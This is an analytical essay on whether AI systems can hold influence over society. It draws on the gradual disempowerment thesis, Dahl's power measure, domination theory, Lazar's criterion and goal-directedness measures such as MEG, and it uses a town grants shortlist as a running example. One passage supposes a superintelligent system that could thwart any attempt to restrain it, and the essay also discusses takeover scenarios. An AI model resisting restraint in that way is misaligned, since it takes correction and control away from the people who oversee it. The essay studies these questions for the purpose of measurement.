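# Whether an AI system can itself hold a share of societal influence

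## What does it mean to hold a share of influence over society?

Influence over society is the ability to make a difference to collective outcomes, such as which laws pass, where public money goes and what most people come to believe. A party can have it by deciding something, by setting the options among which others decide, or by shaping what others believe and want. It used to be safe to assume that every party with influence was a person or a body made up of people. When an AI system changes who gets what, it isn't obvious whose influence that was. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes governments using AI systems to help allocate housing, welfare and visas, and courts using them to inform decisions about pre-trial detention and parole.

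The question matters most to people asking whether humanity as a whole is losing influence over society, a worry that was set out in detail in 2025.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers two reasons why the economy, culture and the state mostly give people things they want, if imperfectly. First, people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, so firms make what workers want. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Customs and ideologies have needed people to adopt them and pass them on, and those that ruined their adherents tended to disappear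 with them.

The argument depends on this need for people. If AI systems came to do most work better and more cheaply, firms that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind firms that didn't, and states would face the same pressure from rival states. As human participation fell, so would the leverage that came with it. People would also be less able to steer society deliberately, because consumers without wages would have little to spend, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters. Trouble in one system would then spread to the others. Companies could spend their new wealth on lobbying, and a state that supported its citizens out of AI revenue would gain power over them that it did not have when they supported it. Eventually people would be disempowered, meaning that they would have lost the ability to shape their own lives or the course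 of their society.

No step in this drift requires an AI system to seize power, or even to have that goal. It is enough for individuals and institutions to follow their local incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could continue even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. This is the main difference from older takeover scenarios, in which a system with hostile aims escapes control.

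The claim about dependence is hard to test because, as its proponents concede, nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human participation. Their nearest historical case is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and tends to be less answerable to its citizens. This case is suggestive, but it tests only part of the claim because rentier states still employ human clerks and soldiers. The thesis is therefore a plausible forecast based on incentives.

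In the milder version of disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer and safer while their part in decisions shrinks. Output and income figures would not show this loss, so one would have to measure human influence itself. The paper sketches some economic, cultural and political metrics for doing so, but it describes what is to be measured in two ways. Most passages describe humans losing influence, while others describe power "effectively handed over to AI systems" or an accumulation of AI influence. Either description works about equally well as a warning. Anyone designing a measure has to choose between them, because a loss of human influence is a gain for AI systems only if AI systems can have influence at all.

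### Power-to and power-over

Political theorists work with two main ideas of power. The first, power-over, is getting others to do what they otherwise would not do. Its classic modern statement is in *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would credit him with any power, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over the drivers.

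Dahl turns this into a number. Let A be the party whose power is in question, B the party that responds, *w* something A might do and *x* something B might do. The amount of A's power is then

M = P(B does *x*, given that A does *w*) − P(B does *x*, given that A does not do *w*).

If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a presidential television appeal and 0.1 without one, the appeal gives the President a power of 0.3 over that vote. If the two probabilities are equal, their difference, M, is zero and there is no power relation. Dahl also points out that M does not depend on the power holder's intentions, so one could in principle compute it for a machine. Dahl limited his analysis to relations among people, though, because he thought they gave him enough to study.

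Power-to is the ability to bring things about, and it does not require a second person. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, quotes the theorist Peter Morriss, who describes it as the capacity "to effect outcomes (states of affairs)". Abizadeh treats power-over as one kind of power-to. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, treats the two as aspects of a single social power, while others hold that they are different concepts that should not be merged. That dispute can stay open. Influence over society is easiest to understand as a power-to, because a collective outcome is a state of affairs, and a party can bring it about with other people's help and without any resistance. Power-over is then one means of bringing it about.

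One refinement that bears on machines is the distinction between power and luck. Someone who always gets what they want because everyone else happens to want the same thing does not have power for that reason. *Power and Luck* (2012) reports a definition by the political theorist Keith Dowding that makes this distinction. He defines your power as the probability of getting what you want, if you act, across all the possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. A change in other people's preferences therefore affects your luck but not your power.

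Causing an outcome is different from accomplishing it. Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. He would not have been robbed if he had not taken out the wallet, but he did not exercise power in getting himself robbed. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, borrows this case from Morriss and concludes that an agent's power is a capacity to obtain what the agent might want, so an outcome counts as an exercise of power only if the agent welcomes it. This standard is stricter than Dahl's. An AI system that changes outcomes but wants nothing could plainly meet Dahl's standard and fail Abizadeh's. Whether such a system holds influence therefore depends largely on whether a party must be an agent to be credited with it.

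### What a share is a share of

A share of influence is one party's influence over a stated set of outcomes, relative to that of all the parties counted. Some theorists, including the political theorist Iris Marion Young, have objected to describing power this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) reports Young's argument that power is a relation and that it is a mistake to treat it as "a kind of stuff" to own and divide. Young also thought this view makes power seem static and obscures the social structures that produce it.

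She seems right that influence is not a substance, but a share of influence doesn't require one. A company's market share summarises many separate purchases, and a share of influence can likewise summarise many separate relations. The objection does show that the summary means nothing until someone has made three choices.

A share of influence depends first on which outcomes are counted. Dahl criticised a well-known study of a Southern city whose leaders had named the ten people they would want behind a major project. The answers suggested a pyramid with a small group on top, but nobody had asked whether the same ten would matter for taxes, schools and attracting industry. In Dahl's own joint work on 34 United States senators, Senator Millikin stood near the top in influence over tax policy and in the lowest group on foreign policy. An AI system might likewise have a good deal of influence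 over what people read and hardly any over what their parliament does.

Someone has to decide which parties can hold a share. Dahl's actors already include offices, governments and nation-states, so including something other than an individual human would not be new. If AI systems are left off the list, their share is zero by definition, and anything they change is attributed to another party or to none.

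The last choice is what counts as the total. Dahl's measure does not supply one, because his differences in probability do not add up to a fixed sum. If a contract needs two signatures, each signatory, given that the other signs, moves the chance of a valid contract from 0 to 1. Each therefore has the full amount of power over it, and together they have twice the full amount. Calculating shares requires choosing a denominator, and that choice partly determines what the measure can find. If the denominator is the summed influence of the parties on the list, the shares always add up to the whole, and the human share can fall only if the list includes something non-human to take up the difference. If the denominator is everything that bears on the outcome, including chance and social structure, the human share can fall without anybody gaining.

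People's share of influence can also fall while their abilities grow. Lazar notes that AI unevenly increases what people have the power to do, and that language models might bring professional expertise to people who can't afford it now. Those people would gain power-to, but their share of influence over collective outcomes could shrink at the same time if others gained more.

### A town hands over its shortlist

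Suppose a town's grants committee receives more applications for public projects than it has time to read. A clerk gives them all to an AI system and tells it to "shortlist the best projects". The committee debates the shortlist carefully, then votes to fund a new roof for the youth club. It never discusses an application from volunteers who wanted to clear the old canal, because the AI system left it off the shortlist.

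The instruction does not define "best", which could mean the projects that serve the most residents, those that serve the residents in greatest need, or those most likely to finish on budget. The system still has to produce a ranking, and any ranking favours some of these meanings over others. If it puts reach ahead of need, nobody at the town hall chose that priority. The committee made a decision by voting, but it chose among options it had not set.

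An AI system's principals are the people and organisations on whose behalf it acts, in this case the company that developed it, the town that operates it and the clerk who uses it. Gap-filling means making choices where the instructions do not settle what to do, as the system did when it interpreted "best". It is hard to say whose influence was at work in that interpretation. A conduit passes on another party's influence without getting credit for it, as the post does when it carries the town's letters. A holder is a party that gets credit for influence in its own right.

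Someone who only passes on another person's influence is easily mistaken for someone who holds influence. Dahl imagined that Senator Hoey always followed the lead of the powerful Senator George. A ranking based on recorded votes would then place Hoey as high as George, although Hoey influenced no one. Dahl called such a senator a satellite. The AI system in the town hall may be a satellite too, but then it must be somebody's satellite, and it is difficult to say whose when the instruction doesn't settle the matter. The clerk had no view about reach and need, and the developer may have trained the system in ways that produced the preference without ever thinking about municipal grants.

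On Lazar's rough test, a system that only applies rules people programmed into it may be just a tool, and the power belongs to the people who put it in place. A system may itself exercise power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control. Lazar thinks dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users in this way. That conclusion seems too quick. The town could rewrite its instruction, read the rejected applications or change supplier, so it formally has control, but it is unclear whether control that nobody uses is "effective". *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* instead defines an agent's power over an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether the outcome occurs, but there is no agreed way to apply "voluntarily" to a language model.

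Someone measuring influence in this town can enter the system's part in the books in any of three ways.

- Pass-through accounting credits all the influence exercised through the AI system to its human principals.
- AI-held accounting credits part of that influence to the AI system, as a holder.
- Human-loss accounting records that part only as influence that humans no longer have, and names no new holder.

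The same shortlist can therefore produce different figures for how much say the townspeople have.

The case for AI-held accounting depends on whether the system meets three conditions. First, it should have goals, so that its ranking serves some identifiable end. Second, it should have stable dispositions, meaning tendencies to choose in a certain way across many situations. A system that favours reach over need this year should also do so next year, in the next town, and when the clerk words the request a little differently. Third, the outcome should depend on the system, so that a different system, or a person working from the same instruction, would have drawn up a different list. A system can meet some of these conditions but not others. One with a steady preference for reach changes nothing if the committee would have funded the same projects anyway, which is Dowding's point about luck.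 A lottery would change who gets the money, but nobody would say that it had influence over the town.

None of the three conditions requires the system to feel anything. Lazar likewise argues that the agency needed to exercise power is quite different from moral agency and does not imply sentience or consciousness. Crediting the system with influence also would not excuse the town's officers. They may deserve all the blame for what happened to the canal project, because they handed over the shortlist without saying what they wanted, even if the choice between reach and need was never really theirs.

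## Must whoever holds influence be an agent?

Philosophers have argued about who can hold power mainly in their work on domination, which is roughly unjust, unchecked power over other people. Domination is narrower than influence, and the AI system in the town hall could affect which projects get money without dominating anyone. But domination requires power, so philosophers' reasons for thinking that something can or can't dominate mostly apply to holding influence too.

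### The neorepublican view

Neorepublicans have revived the ancient Roman idea that to be free is to have no master. The neorepublicans Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), an agent in their sense has a general ability to act intentionally on the basis of beliefs and desires. Laws, customs and institutions lack this ability, so neorepublicans treat them as sources of power rather than as dominators. On this view, slaveholders dominated the people they enslaved, and property law gave them the power to do so.

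This restriction rests on the idea that to complain of domination is always to complain about somebody. A storm can ruin a farmer, but it dominates him only metaphorically, because he has nobody to complain about.

Neorepublicans also think of domination as a capacity. A slaveholder who leaves people alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he liked. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to AI and quotes Pettit's image of a doorkeeper, in which open doors do not make you free if somebody can close one with almost no effort or penalty.

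If capacity is enough for domination, though, everyone seems to be at the mercy of everyone else, since other people could always join forces against them. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List answered that a group dominates only if it is itself an agent, with shared beliefs and intentions and the organisation to act on them. The students in a lecture hall could drive out their professor if they all chose to, but normally they have no such plan. If they had agreed to do it after the next unannounced quiz, they would be a group agent. Lovett also includes what he calls latent teams, such as the diners in an expensive restaurant who have never discussed ejecting a homeless man but can all count on one another, and on the staff, to help.

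The town's grants committee passes this test easily, since it has rules for debating and voting. On the neorepublican view, it holds power over the applicants and exercises that power partly through the AI system. Nobody at the town hall chose reach over need, but neorepublicans can reply that this doesn't matter, because the town could have told the system to put need first. This reply defends pass-through accounting, but it also implies that a committee that reads every application has the same power as one that hasn't looked at any in ten years, as long as both could overrule the system. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment would want to distinguish between these committees.

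This definition of an agent does not require it to be human. If an AI system could act intentionally on beliefs and desires, neorepublicans would have to accept that it could dominate people. Suppose a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than people in almost every field, could thwart any attempt to restrain it, as people who worry about superintelligence usually assume. On the neorepublican view, people would then be unfree even if the system always treated them well, because they would depend on its goodwill, as a pet depends on its owner's. To be free, they would need an effective way to contest its decisions, which by assumption they lack. Its designers might try to build a system that could never want to act against people's interests, but it is unclear whether something with desires so tightly fixed would still be an agent, and only agents can dominate.

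In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) rejects the premise that liberty requires eliminating every possibility of interference, which he thinks is neither possible nor desirable. He understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. A reliably friendly system would threaten liberty much less on that understanding, although Lazar thinks unequal power also strains equality and a society's ability to govern itself.

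The argument about friendly AI shows only what would follow if an AI system held this kind of power. The town's system plainly doesn't, since the town can cancel its contract. The argument still matters for measurement because it implies that people's satisfaction with the outcomes is poor evidence of how much influence they have kept.

### Power with nobody in charge

Other philosophers think that social structures can dominate too. The idea goes back to critics of industrial capitalism, including American labour writers who pointed out that a worker with no land or tools had to work for some boss, even though no particular boss forced him to. William Clare Roberts finds a related idea in Marx, that markets make people produce whatever is most profitable, even if they think something else would be better to produce, because producers who do otherwise go out of business.

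Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan, two recent defenders of structural domination, focus on people's standing in society. Gädeke asks whether a mugger dominates his victim. If the mugger has just escaped from slavery in the American South and his victim is an elderly slaveholder, the mugger has unchecked power over the other man for a few minutes. But it would be strange to call him the dominator, because under law and custom others may still own him. Gädeke concludes that a society's norms decide who dominates whom, and that these norms can dominate people who never meet an individual dominator. Hasan goes further and claims that individuals as such never dominate.

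On this view, a person can be a conduit for influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Václav Havel's grocer in communist Czechoslovakia, who extends the regime's reach by putting its slogans in his shop window. Sharon Krause remembers her mother telling her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Her mother did not invent that norm, and it may have constrained her as much as it constrained Krause.

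The AI system in the town hall could be a conduit in this sense. Suppose it learned its preference for reach from thousands of reports in which charities boast about how many people each project reached. It would be passing on a habit of the charity world that neither the town nor the developer had chosen. This seems a plausible account of much gap-filling, and it implies that the system might be a satellite of no one in particular.

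The same encyclopedia entry describes a case much closer to AI, taken from the economist Yanis Varoufakis. In some warehouses and delivery firms, algorithms have replaced human supervisors. They assign the work, set the standards themselves, and cut the paid hours of people who fall short, or even dismiss them. The workers typically have no way to contest this. The entry suggests only that this may be a modern equivalent of having a master without any agent being the master.

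A neorepublican would answer that the company is the master. The company installed the software, gave it the power to dismiss people and offered no appeal, and it could introduce one at any time. Hasan calls this kind of answer the facilitation view, according to which structures make domination possible without themselves dominating. The view seems right about the power to dismiss. It is less convincing about the standards, if the algorithms generate them, because then no manager decided how fast a worker has to be to keep the job.

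The structural view is hard to turn into a measure. If norms and markets can hold influence, so presumably can the law and the English language, and a list of holders that includes all of them would be of little use. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar reserves "power" for agents on practical grounds. He argues that other concepts adequately describe how structures distribute opportunities, but none describes the relation between someone who has power and someone subject to it. That seems a good reason to keep structures off the list. The structural theorists are right, however, that people can lose control over their lives without anybody else gaining it, and human-loss accounting can record such a loss.

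### Lazar's criterion

Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* is mostly about systems through which people deal with one another, such as social media, search engines and chatbots. When he writes that such a system exercises power, he usually means that it enables its designers or deployers to do so. But he argues that an AI system itself exercises power when it makes decisions that materially affect people's prospects, options and attitudes in ways that its designers and deployers cannot foresee and control in advance. He doesn't think this stops it from being a tool. A company can have power over people through its chatbot while the chatbot also has power over them.

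His main example comes from how companies train language models to behave well. The developer first trains a model to follow instructions. One copy of the model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and another copy ranks the answers against a list of written principles, which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls a constitution. The developer uses these rankings to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the original model to produce answers that score well. The developer repeats the process, with new principles where necessary, until the model's answers are reliably acceptable.

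Claude's first constitution left a lot open to interpretation. It drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and also asked for a non-western perspective. Many of its clauses overlapped, and it presented all of them as equally important. Lazar infers that the model did much of the interpreting itself, without human input. He adds that the model has some part in determining when it is safe to release, because nobody can formally guarantee how it will behave and developers have to rely on huge simulations that AI systems monitor. He concludes that when Claude refuses a request, both Anthropic and Claude are exercising power over the user.

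The example shows that a model fills gaps during training, but it is weaker evidence that the result is out of the developer's control. Developers look at the model's answers and adjust the principles and the training until they are satisfied. They could also rank the principles, which would leave the model less to work out. Their control doesn't extend to behaviour they failed to notice or would not have thought to test, such as how a model ranks applications for municipal grants. There may be a great deal of such behaviour, but finding out would require examining particular systems.

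The answer also depends on how one reads "foresee and control". Lazar sets aside AI systems that only help officials decide how to allocate resources, because they don't connect people to one another, but his criterion covers AI systems in general, so one can apply it to the shortlist. The town could not foresee that the system would favour reach, but it could have controlled this by writing "put the neediest residents first". The system therefore had power over the canal volunteers if it is enough for either foresight or control to be missing, but not if both must be. Lazar explains that the system's decisions are not "substantially in the control" of those who design or deploy it, which suggests that control matters more. This again raises the question of whether control that nobody uses counts.

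Plenty of other things affect people in ways that nobody can foresee or control. The weather can ruin a harvest, and a market can close a factory. If the committee had rolled dice for the money, the result would have mattered just as much to the canal volunteers, but nobody would say the dice had power. Lazar can reply that dice don't make decisions, but then he has to say what a decision is. He gives part of an answer in a footnote, where he writes that algorithmic systems may merely simulate agency in any richer sense. For his purposes, it is enough that they can represent their environment as it changes and act within it to achieve a set of goals.

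That rules out dice and the weather, which represent nothing. Markets are harder to rule out, because prices respond to shortages and so arguably represent them. But although buyers and sellers have goals, it is difficult to name a goal that the market itself acts to achieve. Lazar also contrasts structures such as laws and languages, which change slowly and which nobody can redirect alone, with Facebook's News Feed, where Mark Zuckerberg could simply decide to change how posts were ranked. This contrast is a problem for Lazar, because if AI systems differ from markets partly because their owners can redirect them at will, that is also a reason to say that the power belongs to the owners.

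Even with the footnote, the criterion lets in too much. Suppose a system ranks projects strictly by the number of residents served and breaks ties at random, and the canal project loses on a tie. The system represented the applications and pursued a goal, and nobody could have foreseen the result. But the canal project lost by chance, just as it would have with dice. The system deserves credit for the result only if its pursuit of a goal explains the part that people did not foresee. An unrequested preference for reach would qualify, provided it really is a preference and shows up in other shortlists too.

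There is also some tension within Lazar's essay. In another footnote he writes that a person's social relations with a bot are so far reducible to relations with the people who design or deploy it, though generative AI may change this. In *Automatic Authorities* he treats power as a social relation. If both claims are true, it is not clear how Claude's power over its users can be anything beyond the power of the people who design or deploy it. He could reply that power is an exception to the reduction, but he would need to explain why.

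### How much agency an AI system has

So far the question has been whether an AI system is an agent, as if the answer had to be yes or no. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher that they updated in July 2026, treat agency as a set of capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. They list seven:

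- representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it
- having or acquiring goals and directing resources towards them
- assigning expected values to the available behaviours
- selecting a behaviour on that basis or some other
- planning over time and monitoring progress
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this more or less without outside control

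A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has a little of this, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see no reason not to call either an agent, as long as one remembers how limited they are. A grain of sand in a current may trace the same path as the larva, but it isn't organised to get anywhere.

They also think that for now people mostly set the goals of AI agents from outside, as a passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and that the agent's freedom consists in choosing sub-goals and plans. But when a goal is vague, choosing a sub-goal can amount to choosing the policy. A passenger who asked only to go "somewhere nice" would leave the taxi to choose the destination. In the town hall, the clerk's goal was "the best projects", and choosing reach over need was part of working out what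 that meant, so the fact that people set the goal doesn't show that the influence was theirs.

Treating agency as a matter of degree suits a measure of influence better than setting a single threshold, but it leaves open how much agency is enough. A vacuum cleaner has goals of a sort, yet an account of who influences society doesn't need to include it. Whether it makes sense to attribute goals to a language model, and how to measure this, is a separate and more technical question.

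### The view that AI is always a tool

*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) bluntly states the view that AI systems are always tools, which philosophers call instrumentalism. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and she counts digital assistants as robots. She argues that people determine a robot's goals and behaviour, whether directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence, and that there would be no robots without deliberate human decisions to make them. When a tool does damage, the operator is normally at fault, or else the manufacturer, so she considers it a mistake to suggest that "the AI itself makes the decision".

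Bryson worries about what people would do with that suggestion. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi, and the railway has quietly reduced what it owes its passengers to what a machine can provide. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison on a few bad privates, which lets their commanders escape blame. In *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a post for the blog of the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, she argues that talk of "killer robots" protects the people and organisations that are really responsible, because "people use robots to kill or replace each other". Timaite and Castelle (2025) share the concern in *Agents Without Agency*. They argue that agency is a status people confer in social interaction rather than a property that could be found inside a model,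 and that calling models "agentic" can help shift blame away from the companies that make them.

These are good reasons to be careful about assigning responsibility, but they do not show that an AI system has no influence. Bryson describes a digital assistant as "an agent, an actor, living in and changing the world", so she accepts that it makes a difference. She also asks which metaphor for robots is accurate and which it would be wise to adopt, and her strongest arguments concern the second question. If crediting AI systems with influence would encourage companies to evade blame, that is a reason to publish the figures carefully, but it does not make them incorrect. It becomes a problem for measurement if the figures hide what people did.

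Her claim that people determine a robot's goals even when it learns them fits some cases well. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only while the test was running. The software carried out the deception, but people at Volkswagen wanted that result and got it. The claim fits the town's shortlist less well. The developer did cause the system's preference for reach, in the sense that a different training process might have produced a different preference. But the case of the robbed almsgiver showed that someone can cause an outcome without exercising power over it. If nobody at the developer had reach in mind, or would have recognised it as something they wanted, then they determined the system's goals only in the weak sense in which a company's founders determine everything the company later does.

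Keeping people responsible also doesn't require denying that AI systems do anything. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and apply this to recent lawsuits, including wrongful-death claims against a chatbot provider. Such a finding would not make the system a person or give it moral standing, and they argue that people would remain fully responsible. Instrumentalists may still doubt, perhaps rightly, that judges and journalists would maintain these distinctions in practice.

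### What companies can and cannot show

People already credit influence to things that aren't human beings. They say that an oil company influenced a vote, even when they couldn't name anyone who worked there. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right and can bear a responsibility that is not reducible to that of their members. Chai and Railton describe companies and public institutions as artificial agents that we already have. A company can outlive all its members, own property that belongs to none of them and pay a fine as a unit. It does all this without a unified mind or any feelings of its own, so the lack of these would not by itself rule out an AI system as a holder of influence.

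Legal scholars have used the comparison with corporations to argue that robots could be held responsible. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote Lawrence Solum's observation that corporations can be criminally liable although they are not human. Holding influence requires less than being responsible. We can say that an oil company has influence over a vote without deciding whether it deserves to be punished, and the same would be true of an AI system.

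However, a company differs from an AI system because it consists of people. They make its decisions in meetings, and they can vote against a plan, leak it or resign. When a company gains influence, some people usually gain it too, even if they are few and rich. An AI system has no members, so if it holds influence in its own right, that share does not belong to any group of people. Counting AI systems as holders of influence can therefore show humanity as a whole losing influence, which a list of only people and companies could not.

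It is also easier to find out what a company has decided than what an AI system has, because a company has minutes, votes and officers with the authority to speak for it. The town's AI system has no such record of a decision to put reach ahead of need. Somebody could ask the system for its reasons, but the answer would be another output, and they would have to check whether it explained the ranking. The evidence for an AI system's goals therefore has to come mostly from its behaviour, and perhaps from its internal workings.

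Bryson sees the company as a warning rather than a model. In a list of her own work, Bryson (2025) highlights a phrase from an earlier paper, "AI legal personality would be the ultimate shell company". A shell company exists on paper and can hide its owners or shield them from liability. Bryson (2026) argues in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that anything a manufacturer can quickly replicate would become "just a vector of power for capital" if it were given responsibility. The large models that are harder to replicate are, in her view, corporate infrastructure, and corporations aren't people either. Her objection is to legal personality, which nobody needs to grant in order to measure influence, but her warning has some force for measurement too. If a developer deliberately trained its models to favour its own products, it would be wrong to credit the models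 with the resulting influence, however many copies were running and however independent each one looked.

### Conditions that most of these views share

Lazar has a compact test for when one party has power over another. If A can substantially affect B, has the ability to do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent, Lazar writes in *Automatic Authorities*, then A very likely has power over B. Together with his requirement about goals, and the repair that the random tie-break made necessary, this gives four conditions for a holder of influence:

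- It makes a difference to people's prospects, options or attitudes.
- It selects among alternatives, so that it could have done something else.
- It represents its circumstances and acts in them towards goals, and its pursuit of those goals explains the difference it makes.
- No other agent effectively controls it in the matter at hand.

Neorepublicans would want the third condition to require beliefs and desires as well. Structural theorists disagree most, since they would drop that condition entirely. Instrumentalists could accept all four conditions and still insist that no AI system ever meets the last one, because some person or company always has the final say.

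The AI system in the town hall chooses among alternatives whenever it draws up a shortlist, and it makes a difference if the committee would otherwise have funded something else. It is harder to tell whether the system was pursuing a goal when it put reach ahead of need, or only produced a ranking that makes it look that way. Even if it was pursuing a goal, the town may still have been in control through an instruction that the clerk could easily have changed but didn't.

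## Do AI systems pursue goals, and whose goals are they?

Nobody told the town's AI system to pursue reach, and nothing in its output described reach as a goal, so anyone who thinks it had that goal has to infer this from its shortlists. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of when such an inference is justified.

### The intentional stance

Dennett distinguishes several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as its makers intended. Someone taking the intentional stance predicts its behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent", with beliefs and desires that govern its choices. In his view, a system has goals to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance.

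*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three things. Physics describes a falling stone better than a goal does, because a desire to reach the ground would not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short.

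The town's system might or might not count as pursuing a goal. Suppose the application form has a box for the number of residents served, and the system ranks projects by that number. This sorting rule then predicts the shortlist as well as the goal of reaching the most people does. But suppose applicants describe their projects in their own words, so that one gives visitor numbers, another lists the streets on a bus route and a third mentions two schools. If the system still favours whichever project reaches the most people, its choices could be predicted from that goal but not from any short sorting rule.

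Orseau and colleagues express the comparison as a probability. They start with even odds that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve some goal, or a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. After watching it behave, they calculate

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the probability of that behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and D is the same average over the possible devices. In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. A device chooses each move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. They report that some paths fit a device better and others fit an agent better, and that a triangle can still count as an agent if it only rarely switches balloons.

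### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The probability that a system is an agent is different from how strongly it pursues a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score for how strongly a system pursues a goal, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The score is high when assuming the system pursues that goal predicts its behaviour much better than random guessing would.

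Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The researcher first draws a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. S is the side the cheese is on, D is the direction the mouse takes and T is whether it gets the cheese. S affects D, and the two together determine T. The researcher then supposes that D is a decision and that the mouse is maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

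A goal does not predict any particular behaviour until one also assumes how good the mouse is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of skill. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. (A policy gives the probability of each move in each situation.) Choosing the most random policy, the one with maximum entropy, avoids assuming any habits beyond the pursuit of the goal. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

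q(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × U(d, s)),

where U(d, s) is the expected utility of going in direction d when the cheese is on side s. If β is 0, the mouse moves at random. The larger β is, the more reliably it goes to the cheese, and if β is negative it tends to run away. The score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log q(D | S) − log(1/n)],

where n is the number of options and the average is over what the mouse actually does. The first term is how well the best-fitting policy predicts the mouse, and the second subtracts what a random guess would achieve. If there are several decisions, one adds up the terms for all of them.

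Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, which makes β equal to log 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50 in natural logarithms. A coin toss would get log ½, or about −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

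Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead make the score negative in such cases.

Researchers often don't know which goal to test. They might suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. They can then choose the outcomes that the goal might concern and search for the utility function over those outcomes with the highest score. For the mouse there are effectively only three candidates: it prefers getting the cheese, prefers missing it, or doesn't care. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to improve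 the fit. This search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The player has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it a square towards the edge. When they made the player move at random some of the time, its score for the stated goal fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.04 with 60%. They then widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and the best policy for each scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 for the stated goal. A larger goal is easier to reach by chance, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the player was pursuing it. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the player's behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the player always headed for the nearest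 goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

The stated goal accepted any of four squares, and the player consistently chose the nearest ones. Every step lost the player a point, so this choice met the stated goal with the fewest points lost, even though it looks like a small case of gap-filling. A narrower goal can therefore predict a system's behaviour better without being the system's own goal.

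Applying MEG to a language model requires care in choosing which outcomes to count. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards producing those outputs, so scoring a model on its own text would not be very informative. For the shortlist, a tester would instead count a later outcome, such as how many residents the chosen projects serve. One of the paper's theorems shows that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, and nothing else connects them, then it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. A tester could therefore look for goals in the shortlist without waiting to see how the money was used, but could not tell whether a goal found there was an end or only a means.

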